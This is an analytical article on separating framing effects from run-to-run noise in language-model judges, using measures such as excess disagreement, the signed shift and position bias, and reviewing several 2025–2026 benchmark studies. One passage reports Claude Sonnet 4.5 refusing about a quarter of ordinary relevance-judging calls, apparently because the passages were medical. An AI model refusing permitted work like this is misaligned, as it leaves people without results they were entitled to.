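The share of choices that change is always at least the size of the signed shift, and it can be much larger. Marioriyad and colleagues' "verdict shift rate" could be either measure, because they define it in two ways. In their text, it is the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but in the caption to their results for dates, it is a difference in how often the judge picks the first text, which is a signed shift. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study using the same kinds of labels, also computes a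 net shift. If the caption is right, Claude 3 Haiku's 71 points mean that at least 71 of its 100 choices changed, while Gemini's 9 points could come from nine changed choices or from many more that mostly cancelled out.

Numerical ratings allow finer measures. One is the average absolute change, which ignores direction. If one essay goes from 7 to 5 and another from 5 to 7, the signed shift is 0 and the average absolute change is 2. Camuffo and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points by which ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into another. When they asked GPT-5 to compare two business plans with more extensive reasoning, its average score rose from 54.57 to 65.00. The Wasserstein distance was 10.43, the same as the rise in the average, so the distribution moved upwards as a whole. The Wasserstein distance works well for repeated ratings of one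 item, but across different items it can miss changes altogether. The two essays above have one 5 and one 7 under both framings, so the distance is zero even though both ratings changed.

Someone estimating what share of a company's AI outputs are unsafe needs the signed shift, while someone who blocks individual outputs needs the share of verdicts that change. Random variation between runs tends to cancel out in the signed shift but adds to the share of changed verdicts, so that share means little until the evaluator subtracts the disagreement expected from repeats alone.

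### One statement, ten attributions

Germani and Spitale ran the largest of these experiments on stated authorship, published in *Science Advances* in November 2025. The preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), describes the method in detail. Four models each wrote 50 statements on every topic, 4,800 in total: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. The same models then served as judges, rating their agreement with each statement from 0 to 1 and adding a brief explanation.

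Each judge saw each statement in ten versions. The blind version gave only the topic and the text. The other nine added a phrase describing the author as "a person", a person from France, China or the US, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models in the study. Most of these attributions were false. Comparing "a person from China" with both the blind version and "a person" helps to separate the effect of nationality from the effect of mentioning any author.

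Without a stated author, average agreement was mostly above 90 per cent. It fell for all four judges when the statements were attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.18 points. On politics and international relations, its agreement fell by 24.43 points and Grok 2's by 14.22. The drop was 2.64 points for o3-mini and 4.51 for Mistral, although Mistral's was not statistically significant. Attributing statements to "a person" raised o3-mini's average by 0.67 points and slightly lowered the averages of the other three judges.

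The effect varies widely by topic. Politics and international relations accounts for an eighth of the statements but about half of DeepSeek's total drop. Within that group, the Chinese attribution lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 23.19 points on the war in Ukraine but raised it by 1.17 points on the war in Gaza. Since the group's three topics have equal numbers of statements, these figures imply an average drop of about 51 points on the third, Taiwan's sovereignty. The University of Zurich's announcement of the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, reports a reduction of "up to 75 percent" on topics like Taiwan, which is an extreme rather than the average. Environmental topics showed no visible effect, and on healthcare several judges rated statements lower when they were attributed to an American.

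Germani and Spitale argue that this happens because the models expect a person to share their government's position and lower the rating when the statement doesn't fit, not because of hostility to Chinese people. The models' explanations support this account. DeepSeek's objection to one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence was that a Chinese author should follow the One-China Principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. The judge may have started to assess whether the statement suited its author instead of answering the question it was given.

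The study did not measure whether a judge gives the same rating when asked twice. The total of 192,000 ratings equals 4,800 statements times four judges times ten versions, so each judge rated each version of a statement once. The software repeated a request only after an error. Germani and Spitale report high "intra-model agreement", but they use the term to mean that a model agreed with statements it had written itself.

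A single rating per version is enough to establish the larger average shifts. Suppose each rating had random noise with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a lot for ratings that cluster above 90. The difference between two ratings of one statement would have a standard deviation of about 28 points, but the average over 4,800 statements would have a standard error of only 0.4. DeepSeek's drop of 6.18 points is about 15 times that standard error. This calculation assumes that the noise is independent between calls. A change in the service between conditions could violate that assumption, but it would be unlikely to produce large drops on Taiwan and Ukraine and a small rise on Gaza.

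The striking individual cases are less secure. DeepSeek rated a statement on Taiwan 0.85 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China". Grok 2's rating of a statement supporting universal healthcare fell from 0.95 to 0 when the statement was attributed to an American. The attribution probably contributed to both reversals, given the explanations and the average shifts. But Germani and Spitale picked these examples from thousands of pairs, and the largest gaps will tend to occur where noise added to the effect of framing. If they sent each of the two Taiwan prompts ten times, the gap might remain at 0.85 or shrink to half that.

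The sizes of the average shifts may not apply to current systems either, since the four models date from late 2024 and January 2025 and newer ones have replaced them. The University of Zurich recommends that users run an evaluation with and without the source. This is a small-scale matched design. For a single text, it has the same weakness as the individual reversals unless the user also repeats each version.

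## How is run-to-run noise separated from a framing effect?

An evaluator usually can't tell whether the framing or run-to-run noise changed the verdict on a single item, but she can estimate how often each happens across many items. Suppose a language model labels 100 records of AI agents' actions, and 12 labels change when the evaluator rewords the instruction. If 9 labels change when she reruns either version without changing it, the rewording accounts for only about 3 of the 12.

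*Repeat disagreement* is 1 minus repeat agreement, or 9 per cent in the example. *Excess disagreement* is the disagreement between two framings minus the repeat disagreement expected when the framing does not change, which is 3 percentage points in the example.

Comparing a judge with its own earlier verdicts is not enough to remove run-to-run noise. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) measures a flip rate, which is how often a judge's verdict on a passage changes when textual noise is added, and claims that using the judge's own verdict on the clean passage as the baseline "factors out" its inconsistency. This baseline removes differences between judges, such as one model's general leaning towards a particular answer, but the flip rate still includes verdicts that would have changed on a second run of the clean passage. The preprint's main test is safer because it checks whether changes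 in one direction outnumber changes in the other, and run-to-run noise alone produces both equally often on average.

### Deriving the correction

Take one item and a judge that can return any of several verdicts. Let $p_k$ be the probability of verdict $k$ under the first framing and $q_k$ its probability under the second. If the calls are independent, the chance that both framings produce verdict $k$ is $p_k q_k$. Adding up over all the verdicts gives the expected agreement for each kind of comparison:

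$$\text{cross-framing agreement} = \sum_k p_k q_k$$

$$\text{repeat agreement} = \sum_k p_k^2 \ \text{(first framing)}, \qquad \sum_k q_k^2 \ \text{(second framing)}$$

Subtracting the average of the two repeat disagreements from the cross-framing disagreement gives

$$\left(1-\sum_k p_k q_k\right) - \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1-\sum_k p_k^2\right)+\left(1-\sum_k q_k^2\right)\right] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2$$

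Excess disagreement is therefore half the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) uses this result to interpret a similar correction. Excess disagreement is zero when the framing leaves every probability unchanged and positive otherwise. For a set of items, it is the average over the items.

If a judge never varies, each probability is 0 or 1, and the excess is the share of items whose verdict changes. If a judge varies, the formula requires the calls to be independent, and fixing the random seed can break that independence. Repeats of the same prompt then always agree, so the evaluator subtracts nothing for noise. A reworded prompt may still lead to a different draw, in which case the evaluator would count ordinary sampling noise as a framing effect.

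### Why each framing needs its own repeat

Repeating only the original prompt saves money but can hide a framing effect. Suppose a judge labels one agent's record "unsafe" 60 per cent of the time under the first framing and every time under the second, so that $p = (0.6, 0.4)$ and $q = (1, 0)$. The two framings agree with probability $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$ and disagree with probability 0.4. Two runs of the first framing disagree with probability $1 - (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48$, while two runs of the second never disagree.

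| Framing repeated | Disagreement between framings | Repeat disagreement subtracted | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| Second only | 0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Both, averaged | 0.40 | 0.24 | +0.16 |

The same judge and two prompts give a negative, large or moderate effect, depending on the baseline. Repeating only one framing produces an error of half the difference between the two repeat disagreements, here 0.24 in either direction. The error disappears only when both framings are equally noisy, which the evaluator can't know without repeating both. The baseline also matters in practice. For one change of instructions, Yorke (2026) reports in *Behind Aggregate Scores* an excess of 20.5 points with a baseline from the original setup, 36.0 with one from the altered setup and 28.2 with one from both.

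The −0.08 means only that switching from the first framing to the second would change slightly fewer verdicts than rerunning the first. It is a poor measure of the framing's effect, because the switch raised the probability of "unsafe" by 40 percentage points.

Yorke counts a change in verdicts as part of the effect of the instructions even if the new framing only makes the judge more decisive. The second framing arguably did only that, since "unsafe" was already the more likely verdict. Yorke's approach seems right for anyone who will use single verdicts, because 40 per cent of them would otherwise have been "safe". Someone who always takes the majority of many runs has less reason to care about such a change, and would do better to compare the majority verdicts directly.

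A negative excess appears in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* by Weng, Feng and Xie (2026). They asked judges to label agents' records under a written safety policy and under rewrites meant to preserve its meaning. They ran the original policy three times and each rewrite once, so their baseline covers only one framing. For GPT-5.4-mini on R-Judge, a public collection of agents' records, the excess was −2.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval −5.0 to −0.7).

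Weng and colleagues attribute the negative figure to greater run-to-run noise on R-Judge's shorter, more formulaic records. But if the rewrites were equally noisy, the noise would also raise the disagreement between framings, and the subtraction would remove it. A more specific explanation is that the verdicts were steadier under the rewrites than under the original policy, as in the first row of the table.

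The way they counted changes may also have contributed. They define an "anchor" verdict for each item as the majority of the three original runs. If they compared the rewrites with this anchor, the two rates in the subtraction aren't comparable, because a majority of three varies less than a single run. Suppose the probability of "unsafe" is 0.9 under both policies, so the rewrite has no effect. Two single runs disagree 18 per cent of the time, but a single run disagrees with a majority of three only about 12 per cent of the time. The excess would be about −6 points. Both rates should be calculated by comparing single runs.

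If each framing is run repeatedly and the calls are independent, the true excess of disagreement between framings over disagreement within them can't be negative. An estimate slightly below zero may be chance, but an interval entirely below zero is a reason to check the baseline or whether the calls were independent.

### Large shifts that produce a small excess

With two possible verdicts, the excess for one item is the square of the change in either verdict's probability, which makes moderate changes look small. If the probability of "unsafe" falls from 0.6 to 0.4, a shift of 20 percentage points, the excess is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, or 4 percentage points. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 gives the same excess.

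The signed shift is therefore an essential companion to the excess. These four invented patterns show what the pair can reveal about 100 records:

| What the second framing does | Signed shift | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the probability of "unsafe" by 20 points on every record | −20 points | 4 points |
| Turns 20 records from always "unsafe" to always "safe" | −20 points | 20 points |
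| Turns 10 records each way, always to always | 0 | 20 points |
| Raises the probability by 20 points on half the records and lowers it by 20 on the rest | 0 | 4 points |

The first two patterns have the same effect on a company's estimated rate of unsafe outputs, but the second is far more concentrated. For two-option verdicts, the excess equals the square of the signed shift plus the variance of the shifts across items. An excess close to the squared shift means the framing moved all the items by similar amounts. An excess well above it means some items moved much more than others, or in the opposite direction.

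The excess also depends on how the software chooses a verdict. For the judge whose probability of "safe" was 0.52 under one wording and 0.48 under another, the excess is 0.0016 if the software samples the verdict, but 1 if it always picks the more likely one.

On scales with three or more points, the excess treats all mismatches the same, so a move from 4 to 5 counts as much as a move from 1 to 5. For numerical ratings, an analysis of variance components takes the size of each change into account and separates the variation in scores according to its source.

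### The upper limit for a noisy judge

Run-to-run noise also limits how large the excess can be. Suppose a judge chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" and has repeat agreement $r$ on an item under both framings. If $p$ is the probability of "unsafe" under one of them, then

$$r = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (2p-1)^2 = 2r-1$$

The probability must therefore lie $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{2r-1}$ above or below one half. The framings differ most when one probability is above and the other is below, which puts them $\sqrt{2r-1}$ apart. Squaring that gap gives the limit:

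$$\text{excess disagreement} \le 2r-1$$

A judge with repeat agreement of 0.95 can show an excess of up to 90 points. The limit falls to 60 points at 0.8, 20 at 0.6, and zero at 0.5, where each verdict is equivalent to a fair coin toss. If the two framings have different repeat agreements, the same limit applies with $r$ as their average. With more than two possible verdicts, the limit rises to the average repeat agreement, because the two framings might have no verdict in common.

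A noisy judge can thus look insensitive to a framing that strongly affects its scores. For example, two judges might each score a record for danger and label it "unsafe" if the score is above 5, with an average score of 6 under the first framing and 4 under the second. One judge's scores hardly vary within a framing, so its label changes every time the framing does and its excess is 100 points. The other judge's scores follow a bell curve around those averages with a standard deviation of 2. Its probability of "unsafe" falls from 69 to 31 per cent, and its excess is only 15 points. The 15 points correctly measure the extra disagreement that a user would see, but they don't show that the framing moved both judges' average scores by the same amount.

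The limit can matter even for the many judges whose overall repeat agreement is above 0.9, because that average can hide a small group of unstable items. Ayyagari's *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran pairwise comparisons of answers ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a collection of difficult prompts, two runs disagreed on 4.9 per cent of comparisons on average. The verdict changed at least once in only 12.5 per cent of comparisons, but within that group two runs disagreed 39.6 per cent of the time.

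Suppose a two-option judge had those figures and a new wording could affect only the comparisons on which its verdicts already varied between runs. Repeat agreement on those comparisons is about 0.60, so their excess can't exceed 21 points. That is 2.6 points over the whole set, whereas a limit calculated from the overall repeat agreement of 0.95 would be 90 points. Framing can also reverse stable verdicts, so the 2.6-point limit doesn't apply in general. But items near a judge's dividing line are likely to be sensitive to both noise and framing, and noise can hide much of the framing effect on those items.

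This may explain why Bellibatlu and colleagues saw an effect disappear in a pilot with a faulty sampling setting, even though repeat agreement was 0.864. They now decline to interpret results where repeat agreement is below 0.90. The cut-off is a sensible warning, but it selects results by a number that is part of the calculation, so an evaluator using it should also report the figures without the cut-off, as they do.

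### Four calls per item

The smallest design that gives a run-to-run baseline for each framing sends each item to the judge four times, twice under framing A and twice under framing B. The two verdicts under each framing give its baseline, and the same four calls also provide the comparison between framings. Each item yields four pairs of A and B verdicts, and averaging over all four uses the data better than comparing only the first runs.

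The evaluator should alternate between calls for framing A and framing B. If she runs all of A on Monday and all of B on Tuesday, an overnight change in the service will look like a framing effect, and the repeats within each day won't reveal it. She should count only items with four usable verdicts.

When a verdict has two options, each item can follow only four patterns. The table shows an invented set of 200 agents' records, where U means "unsafe" and S means "safe".

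| Pattern | Example (A, A / B, B) | Disagreement between framings | Average repeat disagreement | Excess | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four verdicts match | U, U / U, U | 0 | 0 | 0 | 170 |
| Clean reversal | U, U / S, S | 1 | 0 | +1 | 12 |
| Split under one framing | U, U / U, S | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 14 |
| Split under both framings | U, S / U, S | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 4 |

Averaged over the 200 records, disagreement between framings is 10.5 per cent and disagreement between repeats is 5.5 per cent, leaving an excess of 5 percentage points. Subtracting half of the 4 double splits from the 12 clean reversals and dividing by 200 is a shorter way to get the same answer.

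Two calls per framing are too few to measure an effect on one record, so the −0.5 doesn't mean that the framing had a negative effect on those four records. A clean reversal can also happen by chance. If a judge is equally likely to give either verdict under both framings, on average one item in eight will show a clean reversal and one in four will be split under both. Their contributions to the average cancel, as they should when the framing has no effect. With so few calls per item, only the average over many items is informative. To find out whether framing changes the verdict on a particular record, an evaluator needs many more calls for that record.

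### How uncertain is the estimate?

A different sample of 200 records would give a somewhat different excess, and an interval should show how different. The usual method is the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by resampling the data already collected. The evaluator keeps all the verdicts on each record together and draws 200 records at random from her 200 with replacement, so some records appear several times and others not at all. She recalculates the excess from this new set, including both repeat baselines, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval, which runs from about 1.5 to 8.5 points for the invented records.

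An analyst must resample whole items rather than individual calls or pairs of calls, because verdicts on the same item tend to be stable or unstable together. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ten runs give 45 pairs of runs for every comparison, but nearly all the disagreement comes from an eighth of the comparisons. An interval for the average repeat disagreement that treats the pairs as independent would therefore be at least four times too narrow.

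For the same reason, if the judge sees two answers in both orders, the two presentations belong in one bundle. Larger groups may matter as well. Bellibatlu and colleagues drew 250 pairs of passages from only 50 search topics, so they also resampled whole topics, and their conclusions stayed the same.

Resampling items shows how the result might vary with other items of the same type, but not with other rewordings, other judges or a later version of the service. Adding repeats doesn't make up for a small set of items. Repeats help estimate the probabilities for those items more precisely, but they don't show how the framing affects items outside the set.

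### No effect found, or too few items to find one

Suppose the evaluator had only 50 records, with 3 clean reversals and 1 double split. The excess would still be 5 points, but the interval would run from about −2 to 12. Because it includes zero, she wouldn't have established an effect. She wouldn't have shown that the effect is negligible either, because the data would be compatible with a framing that adds 10 points of disagreement.

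By comparison, a set of 2,000 records with 15 clean reversals and 20 double splits has an excess of 0.25 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.7. This interval also includes zero, but it rules out any effect as large as 1 point. Describing both results as "no significant effect" would hide that difference.

The evaluator can estimate in advance how many items she needs. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a study has a good chance (usually 80 per cent) of distinguishing from zero. It is about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate. For the invented sets, this is about 5 points with 200 records and 10 points with 50. Weng and colleagues' planning formula gives similar numbers. They calculate that, when repeat disagreement is 5 per cent, an evaluator needs about 185 items to detect an excess of 5 points and 477 to detect an excess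 of 3 points.

Bellibatlu and colleagues call an estimate "uninformative rather than null" if it is smaller than its minimum detectable effect, as 36 of their 87 interpretable results are. The warning is useful, but the rule is too strict once the data are in, because the interval is then a better guide than the minimum detectable effect. For example, one of their results is a loss of 1.6 points with an interval from 0.4 to 3.2. Its minimum detectable effect works out at about 2 points, so it would count as uninformative under the rule, even though the interval excludes zero.

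An interval that excludes zero is also weaker evidence of a problem than it may seem. Because the excess is a sum of squares, even a trivial difference between two prompts makes its true value positive, and a large enough study will detect it. The evaluator should therefore decide beforehand how much excess would matter for her purpose. Weng and colleagues set a threshold of 5 points in advance, while Bellibatlu and colleagues chose 2 points after seeing their first results. The effect is large enough to matter if the whole interval lies above the threshold, and too small if it all lies below. If the interval includes the threshold, she needs more items.

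Even then, a small excess doesn't rule out an important signed shift. Suppose a framing lowers the probability of "unsafe" from 0.6 to 0.4 on all 200 records. With four calls per record, the expected excess is 4 points, only 1.2 times its standard error, so the study would probably not detect it. The signed shift is 20 points, almost six times its standard error, so the same 800 calls would almost certainly be enough to detect it.

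## How far do the two come apart from one model to the next?

A judge that almost always gives the same verdict when a prompt is repeated may be among the least or the most sensitive to framing. The broadest evidence comes from JudgeSense, a benchmark that Bellibatlu and colleagues built to compare repeats with rewordings. They applied the four-call design to 25 judges, using a reworded instruction as the second framing.

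The 880 items come from four collections that people had already labelled. In the factuality task (250 items), the judge classifies a statement as accurate or inaccurate. In the coherence task (250), it rates a summary from 1 to 5. In the relevance task (250), it picks the passage that better answers a query about COVID-19, and in the preference task (130), it picks the better of two chatbot replies. The last two tasks show each pair in both orders, so a judge that always answers "A" scores 50 per cent.

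Each task has five possible instructions, and each item uses two of them. The differences in wording are mild. For example, one coherence instruction begins "Rate the coherence of this text" and another begins "How coherent is the following text?", and both define 1 as incoherent and 5 as very coherent. Bellibatlu and colleagues didn't have anyone independent check that the instructions in each of the 40 pairs call for the same judgement, but they print every instruction, and the five for coherence have no obvious difference in meaning.

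All the judges ran at temperature zero except Claude Opus 4.7, which doesn't accept that setting. None of the judges was an OpenAI model. The table shows the average excess disagreement for each task, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Task | Judges counted | Average excess disagreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 18.1 points | 11.4 to 24.8 |
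| Factuality | 24 | 5.7 points | 2.9 to 8.5 |
| Preference | 20 | 4.5 points | 1.6 to 7.4 |
| Relevance | 24 | 3.4 points | 1.0 to 5.8 |

These intervals are wide because Bellibatlu and colleagues cluster the judges by developer. Eight companies made the 25 judges, and Alibaba made seven of them. Models from one company tend to share training data and methods, so a weakness in one is likely to appear in the others, and treating the seven Alibaba models as independent would make the averages look too precise. Clustering raises the standard errors by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. With clustering, the data show only coherence and factuality exceeding the study's 2-point threshold for an effect that matters in practice, though preference and relevance may exceed it too.

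Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after review. The paper described the 75 items as coming from public benchmarks, but they were written directly into the program's code. The correct candidate always came first, so a judge that answered "A" to everything looked accurate and perfectly stable. One factuality instruction was worded as a question about whether a response contained errors, which reversed the meaning of "yes", so a judge that answered both versions correctly was counted as contradicting itself. The resulting flip rate was nearly the same for every judge, which suggested a fault in the test.

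The new data don't support the withdrawn version's conclusion that the task matters more than the choice of judge, which was based on only three judges, all made by Anthropic. On coherence alone, the excess differs by 27 points between the most and least sensitive of the 19 judges counted, while the median judge's excess varies by 14.6 points across the four tasks.

### Equal repeat agreement, unequal sensitivity

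Coherence shows the clearest contrasts between judges:

| Judge | Repeat agreement | Agreement across wordings | Excess disagreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.668 | 33.2 points (27.2 to 39.2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 20.6 points (15.4 to 25.8) |
| Mistral Medium | 0.978 | 0.892 | 8.6 points (5.2 to 12.4) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.974 | 0.644 | 33.0 points (27.2 to 39.0) |
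| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.902 | 0.840 | 6.2 points (2.2 to 10.2) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.576 | 20.4 points (14.4 to 26.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.2 points (−6.0 to 6.2) |

Mistral Medium and Llama 4 Scout repeat themselves almost equally well, but rewording lowers Scout's agreement nearly four times as much as Mistral Medium's. Llama 3.1 8B (listed in the benchmark as llama3-8b) gave the same rating on every repeat but changed about 83 of its 250 ratings when the instruction changed. An evaluator who chose a coherence judge by repeat agreement alone would pick this model.

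On one of the two hosts tested, DeepSeek V4 Flash gives different ratings under two different wordings for 37 per cent of summaries, close to the 33 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. But DeepSeek's ratings differ just as often when the same wording is repeated. Averaging several runs could therefore reduce DeepSeek's disagreement, but not Llama's.

DeepSeek may be more sensitive to wording than its 0.2 points suggest, because noise may be hiding a real response. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues set aside results with repeat agreement below 0.90. This excludes 11 of the 98 results, six of them on coherence. Including them would lower the coherence average from 18.1 to 15.8 points and raise the relevance average from 3.4 to 3.9, while the other two averages would barely change.

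The excluded results are still informative. Qwen3-14B is far below the cut-off but shows an excess of 20.4 points. The results also show anyone who has to use DeepSeek in this setup that rewording adds at most about 6 points to an already severe problem.

One result that the cut-off removed had a different fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the calls in the relevance task, perhaps because the passages were medical. Of the remaining replies, 32.7 per cent were unusable under one wording and 12.2 per cent under the other. Its excess of 15.8 points therefore reflects failures to answer in the right format at least as much as changes of judgement.

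In the coherence results, repeat agreement correlates with agreement across wordings at about 0.65 for all 25 judges, mostly because very noisy judges do badly on both. Among the 19 judges with repeat agreement of at least 0.90, the correlation is about −0.24, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few judges. Some weakening is inevitable because repeat agreement varies so little within this group. Still, a test of repeat agreement seems useful for rejecting very noisy judges but of almost no help in choosing among the rest.

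Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar pattern with five judges, including two OpenAI models. They took established judging prompts and had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of each. Five runs of an unchanged prompt gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, but the average across the five wordings was 0.40. Most of the published baselines for repeated runs are close to 0.89 for every judge, so the judges differ mainly in how they respond to rewording. When judges scored answers for correctness, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B had a kappa of 0.85 across wordings, while Alibaba's Qwen3-VL had 0.20.

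No judge was reliably the best. On whether a reply in a conversation was interesting, gpt-oss-120B had the lowest kappa of the five, at 0.15. The rewordings were looser than those in JudgeSense. One prompt, for example, asks whether a response is "understandable" and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which a strict reader might treat as a higher standard. People who compared the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average, so some of the fall in kappa may be a reasonable response to a slightly different question. The baseline is also small, at only 100 samples per model.

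### How much comes from the five-point scale

Coherence is the only task in JudgeSense with more than two possible verdicts, which gives a rating more ways to change. To check how much this matters, Bellibatlu and colleagues regrouped the existing ratings, with 4 and 5 as "high" and 1, 2 and 3 as "low". The average excess fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points, so about three-fifths of the original excess came from changes within a band, such as from 4 to 5.

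The remaining 7.4 points are still more than the 5.7 for factuality, but the gap is smaller than the margin of error on the factuality figure alone. A different dividing line would also have removed a different share. These results give little reason to think that judgements of coherence are especially unstable. They do show that a judge's exact rating on a five-point scale changes much more often than its verdict on whether a summary is good.

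For the same reason, the small excess on relevance is weak evidence that relevance judgements are stable. A judge's preference for passage A may be nearly certain under one wording and slight under another, but its verdict is "A" both times.

The judges were also least accurate on the coherence task. The best of the 25 matched the experts' rounded average rating on 45 per cent of summaries, whereas a judge that always answered "4" would have matched it on 35 per cent.

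### Size and age

Alibaba's Qwen3 family allows a comparison of three sizes from one generation. These are the results for coherence:

| Model | Repeat agreement | Agreement across wordings | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.728 | 0.560 | 16.8 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.576 | 20.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.976 | 0.704 | 27.2 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues exclude the two smaller models here because of the 0.90 cut-off and conclude that size does not predict stability within the family. This is true of the excess, which on relevance goes from 3.2 points to 0.4 and back up to 3.6. But repeat agreement and agreement across wordings both rise with each step up in size on all four tasks, so someone who only wants two wordings to give the same verdict would be better off with the largest model. It has this advantage because it is less noisy, and its remaining disagreements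 come almost entirely from the wording.

The smaller models produced more unusable replies, which the study counts as disagreements, so part of the improvement on relevance and preference does not reflect a difference in judgement. Three models from one family are also weak evidence for any rule about size, and Llama 3.1 8B shows that a small model can be perfectly consistent under repetition.

The pattern is less orderly when models are compared by age. Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated 98.6 per cent of its coherence ratings but kept only 68.8 per cent of them when the wording changed. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash was less consistent under repetition, at 90.2 per cent, but also less sensitive to wording, keeping 84.0 per cent of its ratings. Extra noise can't explain all of the improvement, because on factuality both models repeated over 99 per cent of their verdicts and the excess from rewording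 still fell from 10.0 points to 1.6.

Sixteen judges have repeat agreement of at least 0.90 on all four tasks. Among them, Gemini 3.7 Flash has the smallest average excess, and two recent Qwen models rank fourth and fifth. This contradicts a claim in the withdrawn version that the newest models are the least consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues rightly decline to claim the opposite, because newer models also differ in size, developer and training. They mention Llama 4 Scout, which ranked last, as a recent model that goes against the pattern. But it was released in April 2025, the same month as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they count as old.

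### Repeatability and position bias

Changing the order of two answers is another kind of reframing, and a judge's consistency under it can also differ from its consistency under repetition. Shi, Ma and colleagues measured the two separately for 15 judges in *Judging the Judges*. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 more recent models as judges at temperature zero in March and April 2026. They tested all 21 for position bias on MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot conversations. They also tested some of them for repeatability, 16 according to the paper's text and 17 according to its results table.

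For the repeatability test, each judge compared the same pairs of answers three to five times in both orders. The test–retest figure is Krippendorff's alpha across those runs. The position bias is the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins, and the flip rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the answers swap places. These are six of the judges:

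| Judge | Test–retest | Position bias | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.916 | 0.094 | 8.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash are the two most repeatable judges in the study and also have the two largest position biases. Norman and colleagues call this the "consistency–bias paradox", but it is not a paradox if repeatability and position bias measure different things.

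The position-bias figures themselves don't quite add up. Suppose there are no ties, and let $a$ be the share of pairs for which a judge picks the first position in both orders and $b$ the share for which it picks the second position in both. These are exactly the pairs whose winner changes, so

$$\text{flip rate} = a+b, \qquad \text{position bias} = \frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

The bias can therefore be no more than half the flip rate. For Qwen 3 8B, that limit is about 0.095, but the reported bias is 0.192. Ties, which MT-Bench allows, may explain the discrepancy, because they reduce the first answer's share of wins even when a judge has no position preference. Or the study may report $|a-b|$ without halving it, which would fit a judge whose changes nearly all favour one position.

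The flip rate is safer evidence, and it supports the same conclusion. Qwen 3 8B's individual runs matched its majority verdict 99.5 per cent of the time, so noise can't explain a flip rate of 18.9 per cent. On JudgeBench, a harder set of comparisons with objectively correct answers, its test–retest figure was 0.979 and its flip rate was 36.7 per cent.

MiniMax M2.7 had almost the same flip rate on MT-Bench, but for different reasons. Its runs matched the majority only 94.3 per cent of the time, so noise probably explains about a third of its flips. The rest seem to go in both directions and largely cancel, leaving a position bias of only 0.020, so an evaluator who looked only at the bias would miss these flips.

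### Are the two measures independent?

Norman and colleagues describe within-judge agreement and position bias as "mathematically orthogonal". Their argument is that a judge that always picks the first answer would have near-perfect test–retest reliability and the greatest possible position bias. (Strictly, Krippendorff's alpha on the letters it chose is undefined for such a constant judge.)

This example shows that high repeatability is compatible with severe bias, which is the important practical point. It doesn't show that the measures are independent, and they aren't. The relation behind the upper limit on excess disagreement applies here too: with two possible verdicts and repeat agreement $r$, the probability of "A" on a single item is $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{2r-1}$ away from one half. Averaging over items can't produce a larger distance than this formula gives for the average $r$, so

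$$\text{position bias} \le \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{2r-1}$$

A judge that guesses at random has a repeat agreement of 0.5 and can't have any position bias, while a judge with the maximum bias of 0.5 must repeat itself perfectly. A strong position bias therefore requires some repeatability. But at a repeat agreement of 0.95, the bias can be as high as 0.47, almost the maximum. For judges as consistent as most of those in the study, repeat agreement barely limits the possible bias.

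With only 17 judges in the table, the relationship between the two measures depends on two models and on the choice of statistic. Across all 17, test–retest reliability and position bias correlate at about 0.50, so the more repeatable judges tend to be more biased. Without Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation is only about 0.05. Replacing position bias with the flip rate gives −0.23 for all 17 judges and −0.74 without those two. The sign changes because run-to-run noise adds to the flip rate.

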